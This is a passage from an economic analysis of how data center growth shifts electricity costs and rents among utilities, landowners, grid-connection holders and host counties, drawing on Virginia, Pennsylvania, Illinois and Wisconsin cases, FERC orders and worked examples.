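Under a special contract, a very large customer negotiates its own price with the utility, and the state commission approves the contract, often after agreeing to keep the terms confidential. If the price is below the cost of service, the utility can try to recover the difference from other customers in its next rate case. Few of them will contest the contract, because doing so is expensive and the effect on any one bill is small.

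Martin and Peskoe's clearest example comes from outside the data center industry. Duke Energy offered one of its larger customers a $325 million discount when a more efficient rival was trying to win the customer's business. Duke's internal documents described a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to its other customers, which became public only because the rival sued.

They also blame the formulas for dividing transmission costs. In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of new transmission projects, citing plant closures and the growth of data centers, mainly in Virginia. PJM assigned about 10 percent of the cost to Maryland utilities, which on average collect 66 percent of their transmission costs from households. At that rate, Maryland households would pay about $330 million of the $5 billion. Those households get some benefit, since new lines can make the whole region's grid more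 reliable, but they didn't create most of the need for the projects.

The third way is co-location, though utilities object to this one. Exelon, which owns only wires, warned that it would shift costs to other customers. Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, called that shift a "phantom", arguing that customers would only miss out on a new contribution to costs they already pay. Martin and Peskoe point out that Exelon has its own reason to object, since co-location leaves it with less to build. The two companies had the same corporate parent until 2022. In June 2026 FERC told PJM to revise its proposed rules for these arrangements again, according to *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026).

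Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 state proceedings on data center prices, including 40 on special contracts. They found that commissions frequently approve these contracts in short orders with little analysis, and that few outside parties take part. This is good evidence that oversight is weak, but it doesn't measure how much money has moved from one group of customers to another, and outsiders can't calculate that because the prices are confidential. A short order might mean that the commission approved a bad deal with little scrutiny, or that nobody found much wrong with a good one. Martin and Peskoe accept that a data center could even be overpaying, although they think a utility that charged too much would struggle to attract data centers.

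Martin and Peskoe also combine two gains that go to different people. When a utility sells power below cost, the technology company gets the discount. The utility's shareholders gain from the new lines and plants, and they would earn the same allowed return if the technology company paid the full cost. Shifting costs onto other customers helps shareholders mainly by making it easier for the utility to win the technology company's business. So even if Martin and Peskoe are right about who pays, technology companies could still end up with much of the money.

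### Dominion's 2025 rate case

A rate case in Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centers, set Dominion's base prices for 2026 and 2027. Dominion requested $822 million more revenue in 2026 and a further $345 million in 2027, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025). In November 2025 the commission approved $565.7 million and $209.9 million, Guerra (2025) reports in *SCC signs off on reduced Dominion rate increase*. By 2027, Dominion gets about two-thirds of the extra revenue it requested.

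Groups on different sides of Virginia politics criticized the result. Clean Virginia, an advocacy group, welcomed the commission's refusal to grant Dominion's full request on prices and profit, but complained in *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) that many people's bills would still rise. The Piedmont Environmental Council (2025) warned that Virginians could end up subsidizing infrastructure for another 47 gigawatts of data centers. The free-market Thomas Jefferson Institute's *The SCC Decides* noted that Dominion's profits would rise, while data centers wouldn't pay substantially more until 2027, when a new rate class for the largest customers takes effect.

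The $776 million a year that Dominion won by 2027 is revenue, and much of it will go to costs rather than shareholders. The cut from the original request is also a poor guide to how shareholders fared, because a utility has an incentive to ask for more than it expects to get. On the same day, the Virginia State Corporation Commission approved a 944-megawatt gas plant that Dominion wants to build in Chesterfield County, and that decision may matter more to investors. A commission can hold down the allowed return and still increase a utility's profits by approving more investment on which the utility earns that return.

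Shareholders' profit also depends on who pays for an investment up front. If a data center pays cash for its own power line, regulators normally leave the line out of the rate base, and shareholders earn nothing on it. Shareholders therefore earn more if the utility finances the line itself and collects the money over several decades.

Martin and Peskoe describe a $23 million project in Virginia that commission staff said would probably not have been needed without one data center. Under the existing formula, households would pay about half the cost. In 2026 the commission ordered Dominion to assign some transmission costs directly to the customers responsible. In September, Microsoft was keeping open the option to appeal, according to DiGangi (2026) in *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision*.

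### Profit between rate cases

Shareholders can also gain because commissions update prices only occasionally. A commission sets a price by dividing a utility's costs by its expected sales. If sales then grow faster than costs, the utility keeps the extra profit until the next rate case.

Suppose a utility's prices already cover its costs when a data center arrives and uses a million megawatt-hours a year, roughly what 100 megawatts of computing equipment and its cooling would need at full capacity. The data center pays $20 per megawatt-hour for delivery, or $20 million a year. If the utility spends only $5 million more a year to serve it, the other $15 million is extra pre-tax profit, which adds up to $75 million over five years. At the next rate case, the commission would spread the utility's costs over the higher sales, and customers would get the benefit from then on.

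The delay can also hurt a utility, which earns less than its allowed return if it has to build a lot before the new sales arrive. But in many states the utility largely decides when to file a rate case. It can wait while growing sales are helping it, and file when costs catch up. Some states also let utilities recover certain costs sooner. In Pennsylvania, a surcharge pays for some new investment between rate cases, although it is generally capped at 5 percent of a utility's distribution revenue.

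PPL Electric, which serves about 1.5 million customers in Pennsylvania, went about ten years between increases in its base prices. In its latest rate case, Kimberly Barrow, vice chair of the state's Public Utility Commission, asked the parties to critically examine that gap, according to the commission. The gap doesn't prove that PPL kept an unfair profit, since customers also benefited from unchanged base prices and few large data centers arrived during most of that time. A gap that long would be worth more to shareholders now that demand is growing quickly.

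The case ended in June 2026 with a settlement that gave PPL another $275 million a year. That was over $80 million less than it had requested, according to the Pennsylvania PUC's *PUC Issues Decision in PPL Electric Rate Proceeding* (2026). PPL also agreed not to raise its base prices again for at least two years.

Pennsylvania utilities often resolve rate cases through "black-box" settlements, which set total revenue without specifying the return on shareholders' money. When PECO, which serves Philadelphia, reached one, the commission's benchmark return for electric utilities was 9.90 percent, according to S&P Global (2026). PECO could use that figure for its surcharge. The benchmark is useful for comparing utilities, but commissions base such figures partly on one another's decisions, so the comparison won't show whether they have all been too generous.

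In April 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro wrote to 24 electric, gas and water utilities that "the 20th century utility model is broken," according to Pennsylvania Business Report's *While governor pushes for lower rates, regulators approve increase for PPL Electric*. He wants utilities to justify their returns with a benchmark from a public process, such as one in which investors bid to supply part of the new shareholder money. He has said his administration will oppose rate cases that don't comply.

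If investors in the earlier example bid to provide the money at 8 percent, the commission would have a market price to compare with the utility's 10 percent. The commission would still need to interpret the bids carefully, because an investor might accept a lower return on a share in one finished power line than on a share in a whole utility.

In September, Pennsylvania's utility commission agreed to consider how it sets prices and allowed returns as data centers grow, and rules for cutting off customers when power is short (DiGangi, 2026, *Pennsylvania PUC to consider ratemaking, ROE and curtailment*). If it cut the allowed return on equity by one percentage point, customers would pay $5 million less in profit and about $1.3 million less in tax on each $1 billion of new investment, assuming shareholders finance half of it.

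### The utility as gatekeeper

A utility can't sell a scarce grid connection to the highest bidder, but it can insist on terms that make its income safer. Those terms can create rent even if the allowed return doesn't change. If a long contract reduces the risk enough that shareholders would accept a 7.5 percent return instead of 8 percent, their rent on $1 billion of lines rises from $10 million a year to $12.5 million.

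Two disputes at FERC in 2026 were about such terms. Microsoft is expanding a data center campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where ATC owns the transmission lines and its affiliate We Energies supplies the power. The two utilities proposed a 15-year arrangement in which We Energies would pay ATC for the transmission capacity the campus is projected to need and pass the cost on to Microsoft, according to Wisconsin Watch.

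Microsoft objected that the two affiliates had negotiated the deal without it. According to Utility Dive, Microsoft argued in its filing that large customers could pay twice for the same facilities, and that a fee for leaving early would give ATC a windfall. It also said that ATC hadn't justified charging for the lines during construction, and that We Energies' other customers weren't properly protected. Microsoft asked FERC to appoint a judge to help the parties reach a settlement.

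Microsoft, which has an interest in paying less, and consumer advocates both thought the plan fell short, according to *Microsoft challenges ATC plan for data center transmission costs* (Kiefer, 2026). Wisconsin's commission called the agreements an improvement on past practice that still needed work. ATC says the agreements make whoever causes a cost pay it. ATC is planning more than $2 billion of transmission projects tied to data centers, according to Wisconsin Public Radio (2026). On the terms of the earlier example, those projects would earn ATC's owners $100 million in the first full year, including $20 million of rent.

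The other dispute is over a 1.8-gigawatt, $20 billion data center that PowerHouse Hillwood, a joint venture of two developers, wants to build in Joliet, Illinois. The local utility, ComEd, requires large projects to post collateral and promise about ten years of transmission payments, whether or not they use the power. FERC accepted PowerHouse's contract with ComEd in early 2026 without examining whether its terms were reasonable. It presumed they were because it found that two sophisticated parties had negotiated freely.

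One commissioner, Judy Chang, agreed with the decision but warned that it might not protect ComEd's other customers. In a statement published by FERC, she gave the example of a 600-megawatt data center that promises to pay for at least 450 megawatts of transmission service. If it uses no more than that and requires more than about $200 million of upgrades, other customers' prices go up. They could also pay for the upgrades for 40 years, while the data center's promise lasts only eight to ten years. ComEd's shareholders earn a return on the upgrades whether or not other customers' prices go up.

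In July ComEd moved to cancel the contract. By then it had canceled four of its first eight agreements with data center developers, according to New Project Media's *ComEd cancels half of first TSA cluster, PowerHouse plans to protest*. ComEd said the underlying application for service had been withdrawn and PowerHouse hadn't provided the required collateral. PowerHouse replied that it had spent millions of dollars and wanted to go ahead. It told FERC that utilities like ComEd could use their monopoly power "as a bludgeon". That claim is hard to reconcile with FERC's earlier finding that the two sides had negotiated freely.

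FERC rejected the cancellation in September. A letter of credit for just $1 backed the project, according to *FERC rejects ComEd’s cancellation of PowerHouse Hillwood data center contract* (Howland, 2026). ComEd has bargaining power, since developers have asked it for more than 28 gigawatts, about 1.2 times the most its customers have ever used at once. But even a company with no monopoly would hesitate to reserve 1.8 gigawatts for a developer that had put up so little money.

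### The utilities' reply

Utilities say they need these terms because they can't choose their customers as other businesses can. They have a legal duty to serve everyone in their territory on reasonable terms. If a utility builds a line for a data center that never opens, someone still has to pay for the line, which may be of little use to anyone else. ComEd argues that its contracts protect existing customers from that cost. In January it said its first eight deals would spare them more than $2 billion in transmission costs over a decade, according to Bloomberg's *ComEd Inks Deals to Keep Data Centers From Boosting Energy Bills* (2026). ComEd made that estimate before the cancellations.

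The other defense is that utilities have to raise a great deal of money to serve data centers, and investors can put it elsewhere. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank, argues that if regulators set returns too low, utilities' finances weaken and their borrowing costs rise. In the $1 billion example, a one-point cut in the allowed return saves $5 million, but if lenders then charged half a point more, higher interest would cancel out $2.5 million of that. The utility might also pay more on its other new debt.

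This is a good argument against cutting returns carelessly, but it doesn't show whether 10 percent is too high. Martin and Peskoe point out that regulators often let utilities charge customers for projects that go over budget, so investors face less risk than in an ordinary business. The new contracts reduce the risk further by committing data centers to pay for a decade or more. If data centers or other customers already bear much of the risk of serving data centers, utilities can't use all of that risk to justify their returns.

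## The case that landowners and holders of grid connections gain most

A utility generally has to sell a grid connection at cost, even when developers would pay far more for it. A county that approves a data center doesn't normally charge the market value of its approval either. Much of the difference goes to the landowner. In Northern Virginia, some owners have sold sites for more than ten times what they paid about four years earlier.

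### Land price as what is left over

The most a developer can pay for a site is what the project will earn minus every other cost. Take a 100-megawatt project that sells computing on the terms IREN got from Microsoft, and suppose the developer has no other site. Revenue exceeds costs, including an ordinary return for investors, by $1.2 million per megawatt a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, five years of surplus is worth 3.79 times one year's, so the most the developer could pay for the land is

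100 × $1.2 million × 3.79 ≈ $455 million.

A Texas campus of this size takes up roughly 90 acres, which makes the limit about $5 million an acre.

Land comes last in this calculation because it can't be moved. Most suppliers of other inputs, such as transformer makers, can sell to another project, so the developer has to pay them the going price. David Ricardo argued similarly in 1817 that high grain prices caused high farm rents, not the reverse. If he was right, expensive land is a result of the high price of computing and does little to cause it.

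If Microsoft paid 5 percent less, the limit would drop to about $3 million an acre. A cost that falls on every site, such as a higher property tax, also lowers the limit. An existing grid connection, zoning approval and nearby fiber-optic cable each raise it, because the developer avoids the cost or delay of getting them.

The actual price depends on how many other sites the developer could use. If a cheap one can connect a year later, the owner of the first site can charge at most $120 million, the value of connecting a year earlier, or $1.3 million an acre. Texas has a lot of open land, and prices there are much lower. The National Association of Home Builders' *Data Centers Are Outbidding Home Builders for America's Land* gives the example of land along U.S. Route 67, which rose from between $20,000 and $40,000 an acre to more than $350,000 within a few years. At the new price, 90 acres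 costs about $32 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the buildings and chips.

### Sales in Northern Virginia

The landowners' case is strongest in Northern Virginia. For three recent sales there, both the latest price and an earlier one are available.

| Site | Acres | Earlier price | Latest price | Years between | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Creeks, near Leesburg | 97 | $57 million | $615 million | 4 | 10.8 |
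| Devlin Road, Bristow | 189 | about $51 million | $700 million | about 4 | 13.7 |
| Another site bought by Amazon | 44 | $39.5 million | $120 million | 4 to 5 | 3.0 |

JK Land Holdings, a local company, sold the Twin Creeks land to an affiliate of the investment firm SDC Capital Partners in November 2025. *4 Major Data Center Deals Changing NoVA’s Landscape* (Williams, 2026) confirms the sale price. The price JK Land Holdings paid for the land is less certain because it comes from *Land In "Data Center Alley" Sets New Price Record*, a post that relays reporting by the local outlet Loudoun Now.

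If the $57 million purchase price is right, a 10 percent annual return would have turned it into about $83 million. JK received roughly $530 million more than that. Part of the difference compensated JK for the work of winning approval for five two-story data centers and for the risk of failing. JK had paid about $588,000 an acre, nearly five times the median Loudoun price of about $125,000, so the previous owner had probably collected some of the land's value as a data center site.

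The home builder that owned the Bristow land made far more by selling it than it was likely to make by building houses. CRE Daily's *Data Center Site Demand Fuels Surging US Land Prices* says Amazon's price was 1,272 percent above what the site cost to assemble in 2021 and 2022, which implies a cost of about $51 million. Williams reports that Amazon bought only about 70 percent of a 270-acre site. If the $51 million covered all 270 acres, the builder's gain was even larger.

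Several other Virginia deals fall between $3.5 million and $4.2 million an acre. Microsoft paid $465.5 million for about 124 acres in 2024, and Amazon agreed to pay George Washington University $427 million for a campus of roughly 120 acres, according to NAHB. Merrifield Garden Center, a plant nursery, sold 38 acres for $160 million.

These deals make the news because the prices are extraordinary. Investors who bought land and never got power or zoning approval don't appear in the same articles. The $125,000 median is also a weak baseline, because it includes land that wouldn't suit a data center. SDC paid about 50 times the median, but the premium over otherwise similar land is probably smaller.

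One of the sellers, Fairfax County, is a local government. It has agreed to sell 41.7 acres of a police training site for $166.8 million, or $4 million an acre. After receiving an unsolicited offer, the county approached other businesses, got competing offers and accepted a price above an independent appraisal. It plans to spend the proceeds on new police facilities, so in this case the public receives the gain from the land directly.

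But the Fairfax sale isn't final. It is due to close in spring 2027, and the agreement can end if either side fails to get the approvals it needs. The price is therefore hard to compare with SDC's, because a buyer who can walk away should be willing to promise more than one who takes on the risk immediately.

National land sales for data centers are large, but they don't clearly show that landowners gain more than power plant owners. CRE Daily reports $3.3 billion of these sales in the first quarter of 2026, or about $13 billion a year at that pace. Even if all of it were economic rent, it would be less than the roughly $15 billion a year that plant owners in PJM alone may be collecting. A land sale is a single payment for a site that may host a data center for decades, while plant owners collect every year that prices stay high. However, the land figure leaves out leases, as well as purchases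 of companies that hold grid connections.

Anne Dempsey of the real estate firm Colliers told the industry press that land costs are rising much faster than data center rents, and that many deals no longer make financial sense. If she is right, some landowners are gaining at the expense of buyers, who will not earn back what they paid for the land.

### How much is due to power, zoning and fiber

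A site's price partly reflects its grid connection, zoning and proximity to fiber. Ma's review of research on how companies choose sites ranks power first, fiber close behind and the cost of land among the less important factors. However, the ranking doesn't measure how much each factor adds to the price.

One way to estimate the value of a grid connection is to calculate the cost of doing without it. Based on Modo Energy's figures, on-site gas power would cost a 100-megawatt project about $59 million a year more than grid power. If the project needed gas for three years, a connection would add at most $177 million to the value of the land, or about $2 million an acre on a 90-acre site. This limit applies only where the developer can get engines, gas and an air permit in time. Northern Virginia's two-story buildings may fit more computing on each acre, which would raise the limit per acre.

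Comparing sales would be better still, ideally between two neighboring sites with the same zoning and fiber, only one of which has power. With enough sales, a statistical model could estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. But CRE Daily counts only 16 data center land sales nationwide in the first quarter of 2026. Deeds also record the price, but not necessarily what the utility had promised.

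A deeper problem is that the features are worth much more together than apart. Suppose a farm is worth $10 million. With either zoning approval or a grid connection alone, it would sell for $30 million, because buyers would hope to get the other. With both, it is worth $300 million. The approval therefore adds $20 million if it comes first and $270 million if it comes second. Game theorists often average over the possible orders, a method called the *Shapley value*, which here credits $145 million each to the approval and the connection. This is a reasonable way to divide the added value, but it doesn't describe what anyone gets paid. The county and the utility created most of the value, but the farm's owner can still sell for the full $300 million.

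Restrictions on building can also help landowners. Chuck Kuhn, who manages JK Land Holdings, said that Loudoun's new zoning rules are limiting supply and "driving up values", according to *Land In "Data Center Alley" Sets New Price Record*. Kuhn was speaking just after his company's record sale, but his reasoning is sound, because existing approvals become more valuable when new ones are harder to get.

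Asking prices are much weaker evidence. FOX 5's *Virginia farm worth $2M listed at $50M* describes a 22-acre farm in Woodbridge still zoned for agriculture. The listing agent told the station the price would come down.

### Owners who refuse to sell

Some landowners have turned down large offers. The Guardian reported that Ida Huddleston, an 82-year-old farmer in Kentucky, refused $33 million, or about $51,000 an acre, for 650 acres where a company wanted to build a 2.2-gigawatt data center. Other farmers have turned down as much as $80 million, and some have refused to sell even when developers invited them to name a price.

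These refusals matter for measuring rent because owners differ widely in the least they would accept. An investor who bought a field to resell it might sell for slightly more than its farmland value. A family that has farmed the same land for generations may require many times that amount. If such a family sells for $33 million, its gain is much smaller than the difference between $33 million and the price of ordinary farmland.

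Refusals also raise the value of neighboring land and can give individual owners a lot of bargaining power when a developer needs several adjoining properties. In March 2026 a developer reportedly began offering homeowners in Ashburn's Regency neighborhood about $4.4 million an acre to assemble a 130-acre site, or about $570 million in total. An owner who waits until everyone else has signed could ask for much more, since the developer may have little use for the rest of the land without that lot. Developers can protect themselves by making every purchase conditional on all the others, but then one refusal can end the project.

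### Why a place in the queue is valuable

Economists call a first-come, first-served queue "rationing by waiting". It usually wastes some of the value of what people are waiting for. If a shop sells concert tickets worth $100 for $20, fans may spend hours in line to get them, and the shop gains nothing from those hours.

A speculator can apply for power and do something else while waiting, but a company with customers and a finished building loses much more from the delay. Waiting is therefore a poor way to find out who needs power most.

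An early place in the connection queue works like an *option*, the right but not the obligation to do something later. New England's grid operator has proposed a $50,000 application fee and a $150,000 study deposit. If connecting 100 megawatts a year sooner is worth $120 million, spending that $200,000 makes sense even with a 1-in-600 chance of success. A speculator who splits the gain evenly with a buyer needs a 1-in-300 chance.

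Developers who intend to build have the same incentive to apply in several places. A company that needs one 100-megawatt site might apply to five utilities and keep whichever connection comes first. Together, the utilities then receive requests for 500 megawatts, though the company needs only 100. These extra requests lengthen the queues, which encourages other developers to apply earlier and more often.

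Duplicate requests can also raise costs for people outside the queue. PJM has no queue of its own for data centers and relies on utilities to report the large loads they expect. Reports of projects that nobody will build can therefore raise prices in the capacity auction. PJM (2026) now makes utilities ask large customers whether they have also applied elsewhere, which helps only if customers answer honestly. It also looks for firm commitments before counting a project in the near-term forecast.

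### Selling access to power

Powered-land developers try to profit from the gap between what a connection costs and what it is worth. They typically buy a site, or an option to buy it, then seek zoning approval and an agreement with the utility. If they succeed, they sell or lease the site to a company that will build on it. Utilities often restrict the transfer of these agreements, so a buyer may instead purchase the land or the company that signed the agreement.

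Options on land partly determine who gets the windfall. Suppose a developer pays a farmer $100,000 for the right to buy a field for $5 million within two years. If a utility promises power and the site sells for $100 million, the farmer gets $5.1 million and the developer gets almost all the rest. If the utility refuses, the farmer keeps the field and the $100,000. So landowners as a group can do very well even when many of the original owners get little of the money.

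Bitcoin miners built large sites with their own substations before the AI boom because their specialized computers need a great deal of electricity. When AI companies began offering more for power than mining could earn, the miners' grid connections became more valuable than their mining equipment.

IREN was one of these miners, and its contract with Microsoft shows how much a powered site can bring in. The surplus of $1.2 million per megawatt comes to $240 million a year across the contract's 200 megawatts. The connection alone is probably worth less, because IREN also supplies the chips and takes the risk of running them.

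Another miner, Core Scientific, comes closer to charging only for its site. In June 2024 it agreed to host about 200 megawatts of computing equipment for the AI cloud company CoreWeave for 12 years. It expected about $290 million a year in revenue, or $1.45 million per megawatt. CoreWeave supplies the chips, so this revenue pays mainly for the building, cooling, staff and access to power. Core Scientific's economic rent is the revenue left after subtracting those costs and what it would have earned from mining.

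### What deposits and readiness tests change

A deposit discourages speculation only if the applicant can lose it. Suppose a speculator has a 5 percent chance of getting a connection and reselling it for $30 million. The expected payoff is $1.5 million. If the application fee is $50,000 and the speculator forfeits a deposit of D when the project fails, applying is worthwhile as long as

0.05 × $30 million − $50,000 − 0.95 × D > 0,

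or until the deposit reaches about $1.5 million. A deposit of $2 million would put the speculator off. A serious developer with an 80 percent chance of gaining $60 million would hardly notice it. If the utility refunds the deposit, though, the speculator loses only the interest on it and will probably still apply.

The best recent numbers are for power plants, which have to apply to PJM under stricter rules that require financial commitments and proof of control over the site. PJM (2026) received 811 applications for its first group under these rules and accepted 715, of which 617 remained when the first study phase began in September. Owners who withdrew before then will get their readiness deposits back. The number of projects fell by about a quarter, but some of those no longer in the group may have been real projects that weren't ready, and some that remain may still be speculative.

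The $1 letter of credit in the PowerHouse data center dispute shows how little protection a utility can end up with. Bigger deposits would protect utilities better, but they would also favor companies with a lot of cash. A small developer with a good site might have to sell it to a larger one before the utility studies it.

Requiring proof of land control could shift some of the profit from the queue to landowners, because speculators who once needed only an application would have to buy land or options first. More importantly, neither test changes the price of a connection. A project that passes still gets a scarce connection at cost, so the rent goes to the applicants who are ready first instead of those who applied first.

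### FERC's orders and the grid operators' replies

The Energy Department's October 2025 proposal was meant to make large-load connections "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory", according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). The proposal also supported letting a customer file a joint request with FERC for a data center and a power plant.

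FERC gave six grid operators 60 days from June 18, 2026, to defend or change their own rules, and did not write a single national rule. The six are PJM and the operators for New England, New York, California, the central United States (MISO) and the Great Plains (SPP). Their regions serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity load (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*).

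The orders set the threshold for a large load at 50 megawatts, up from 20 in the Energy Department's proposal. FERC (2026) suggested treating a single site as one load even with several connections, which would make it harder to avoid the rules by splitting up a project. It also encouraged most of the operators to finish studies in 60 to 90 days, check that projects are ready, and require larger financial commitments as projects advance. Developers would have to commit a minimum amount toward the grid upgrades they need, so other customers would bear less of the cost if a data center never opened.

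FERC also said the orders weren't intended to disrupt existing agreements, and that operators should allow reasonable time to finish those close to completion. This is fair to companies that have spent money relying on a contract, but it also means new rules are unlikely to take much of the gain from people who already hold connections.

*Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reported in November that five operators had submitted reforms. PJM proposed studying power plants and large loads together and cutting the expected time from two years to one. It would also impose stricter readiness and financial requirements earlier in the process, after a quick first screening. PJM (2026) asked FERC to rule within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

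Large power buyers are skeptical of PJM's "mega queue", which would combine the queues for new plants and customers' connections. Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that it would slow both. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies that would have to use the process. Still, the risk is real, because a delay in studying one group could hold up the other.

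FERC had already rejected most of an earlier plan that would have let PJM cut power to large loads that hadn't brought matching new generation. It found in October that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A connection subject to such cuts would have been worth less to its holder than one with guaranteed power.

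Under New England's proposal, which would start in June 2027, most studies would take no more than 90 days, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). To get firm service, a data center would need to bring new generating capacity and wait for all the necessary grid upgrades. It could connect sooner by agreeing to cut its power use when local prices exceed $250 per megawatt-hour, which currently happens in about 1 percent of hours. California's August draft, CAISO's *Large Loads Straw Proposal* (2026), leaves the details of deposits and financing to the companies that own the transmission lines.

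In October, MISO proposed a 120-day study for data centers above 200 megawatts that are paired with new generation in the same zone, usually a single state. Critics say this favors utilities that own both power plants and power lines over independent power producers (Howland 2026, *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO’s large load-generation study plan*). If they are right, the faster study would shift some of the value of an early connection from whoever applied first to whoever can build a power plant, often the local utility.

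### Ireland's approach

Ireland sets stricter conditions for new connections than any of the six US operators. Data centers used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and for several years the grid operator, EirGrid, had offered them almost no new connections around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator set terms for resuming connections. A new data center must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the capacity it requests. It must also meet at least 80 percent of its annual demand from new Irish renewable projects, though it has several years to do so.

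These conditions reduce what a developer can pay for land. SemiAnalysis estimates that new gas plants in the United States cost $2.6 million per megawatt. At that price, building enough capacity to match the 114 megawatts that a 100-megawatt project draws would cost about $300 million, though the plant could earn some of that back by selling electricity. If developers can easily build in another country instead, the owners of Irish sites will bear most of the remaining cost through lower land prices. Data centers that connected under the old rules don't have to match their demand, so their connections become more valuable.

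## Tax revenue and tax breaks in host counties and states

A county can tax a data center every year, while a landowner usually sells the site only once. Loudoun County in Northern Virginia expects nearly $1.3 billion from data centers in the fiscal year ending June 2027, about 40 percent of its general fund, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026). Sums like this suggest that host governments collect a large share of the gain. But governments may compete so hard for data centers that they give most of the money back in tax breaks. Virginia is a good place to compare these two views because its counties tax the same computers that the state exempts from sales tax.

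### Why computers are worth taxing

Virginia's counties tax business equipment as well as land and buildings, and most data center investment is in equipment. Operators reported investing $48.6 billion in the state in fiscal 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). About 68 percent of that went to computers, software and related equipment.

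Loudoun also taxes this equipment at a much higher rate than real estate. The local paper Blue Ridge Leader gives the rates as $4.15 and $0.805 per $100 of assessed value. The assessed value of a server falls quickly, though. Until 2026 Loudoun taxed ordinary business equipment on 50 percent of its purchase price in the first year, then on 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, according to the tax consultancy DMA. Data center computers also started at 50 percent. If they followed the same path, $1 billion of servers would bring the county

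$1 billion × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) × 4.15% ≈ $62 million

over five years. The yearly payment would start at about $21 million and fall to about $4 million. Companies typically replace their equipment around then, and the cycle starts again.

The host county spends little on services for a data center, because the facility has few employees and adds no children to local schools. Rizer (2025), in *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*, gives Loudoun's ratio as 26 to 1, which UA Get Involved's advocacy page *Data Centers Can Strengthen Local Budgets & Economies* explains as $26 of tax for every $1 of county services. The ratio leaves out harms that don't appear in the county budget, such as noise for the neighbors.

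### Loudoun's dependence

Buddy Rizer, Loudoun's economic development director, says the money has helped build 32 schools, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. The county has also cut its real estate tax rate from $1.285 to $0.805 per $100 since fiscal 2012. Rizer calculates that this saves the owner of an average home $3,531 a year. The true saving may be smaller, because rising home values allow a county to collect the same amount at a lower rate.

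Other Virginia counties also collect or expect tax revenue from data centers. Prince William collected $293.7 million from them for tax year 2024, up 77 percent in a year (Prince William County, *2024 Data Center Revenue Report*, 2025). Stafford expects data centers to supply 45 percent of the growth in its general fund over five years (FXBG Advance, *A First Look at Potential Fiscal Impact of Data Centers*). Louisa has already cut its personal property tax rate by 15 percent, though its data centers are still under construction (Cville Right Now, *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*).

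A county risks relying on growth that has to end. Data centers supply 69 percent of the increase in Loudoun's tax revenue for fiscal 2027, according to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). Existing equipment loses taxable value every year, so the county needs companies to replace it or build more. But since March 2025, Loudoun has made building harder by requiring its elected board to approve new data centers, except for some applications already under way.

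Loudoun has some time to adjust. Rizer says companies have another 44 million square feet under development, in addition to the 53 million already built. The county has also set up a Revenue Stabilization Fund, financed mostly by data center taxes, to cover shortfalls (Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026)). It is also paying for more construction in cash. Its latest six-year building plan uses $347 million more in local taxes than the plan from two years earlier, but only $64 million more in debt. Construction is a sensible use of unreliable revenue because a county can postpone a new road more easily than it can lay off teachers. But the same budget adds 234 staff positions, and those costs will continue if the revenue falls.

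### One project's ledger

Loudoun's revenue is about $23 per square foot of data center. Revenue per megawatt is more useful for comparing the county's share with everyone else's, and the 100-megawatt project from earlier sections allows a rough estimate. That project costs $38 million per megawatt, with 68 percent spent on equipment, so each megawatt includes about $26 million of equipment and $12 million of land and buildings. The county taxes the equipment on an average of 30 percent of its price over a five-year cycle.

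| Item | Per megawatt each year |
|---|---|
| Tax on equipment | $324,000 |
| Tax on land and buildings | $97,000 |
| County services, at 1/26 of revenue | −$16,000 |
| Left for the county | $405,000 |

The county would clear about $40 million a year from the whole project, assuming no local abatement (a promise to waive part of the tax). If the county waived 80 percent of the equipment tax to win the project, it would keep about $146,000 per megawatt.

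Older data centers probably pay less in tax than this, because AI chips cost more than ordinary servers. In Prince William County, taxes on equipment and real estate bring in almost equal amounts.

On the terms IREN got from Microsoft, the developer's surplus was $1.2 million per megawatt a year. The $421,000 of tax is about a third of that, a large share for a county that supplies neither the power nor the chips. But the tax depends on what the company spent, while the surplus depends on the price of computing. At $20 million per megawatt, the low end of Nebius's large contracts, the surplus would be $11.5 million and the same tax would be less than 4 percent of it. Virginia counties must also value a data center's fixtures at cost less depreciation, whatever income they generate, according to Virginia State Budget's *Real Property Tax* (2026). A county therefore gains when companies build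 more, but hardly at all when a shortage makes existing data centers more profitable.

Some of the $405,000 also compensates residents for living near data centers, so it isn't all economic rent. One retired Loudoun teacher told Marketplace she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop the data centers. If most of her neighbors felt the same, a good part of Rizer's $3,531 saving would only make up for the nuisance.

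Technology companies may not bear the full tax either, since part of it probably comes out of landowners' windfalls through lower land prices.

A county can raise taxes on data centers after they are built. Prince William County raised its tax rate on computer equipment from $3.70 to $4.15 for fiscal 2026, which it expected to bring in another $18 million (InsideNoVa's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025)). The rate then rose to $4.50 for fiscal 2027, according to Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*. This is a mild form of hold-up, limited by the company's ability to put its next generation of chips in another county even though it can't move the building.

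### The bidding contest

A company has much more bargaining power before it builds than after. If it can build elsewhere, it only has to leave the host county or state slightly better off than it would be without the project.

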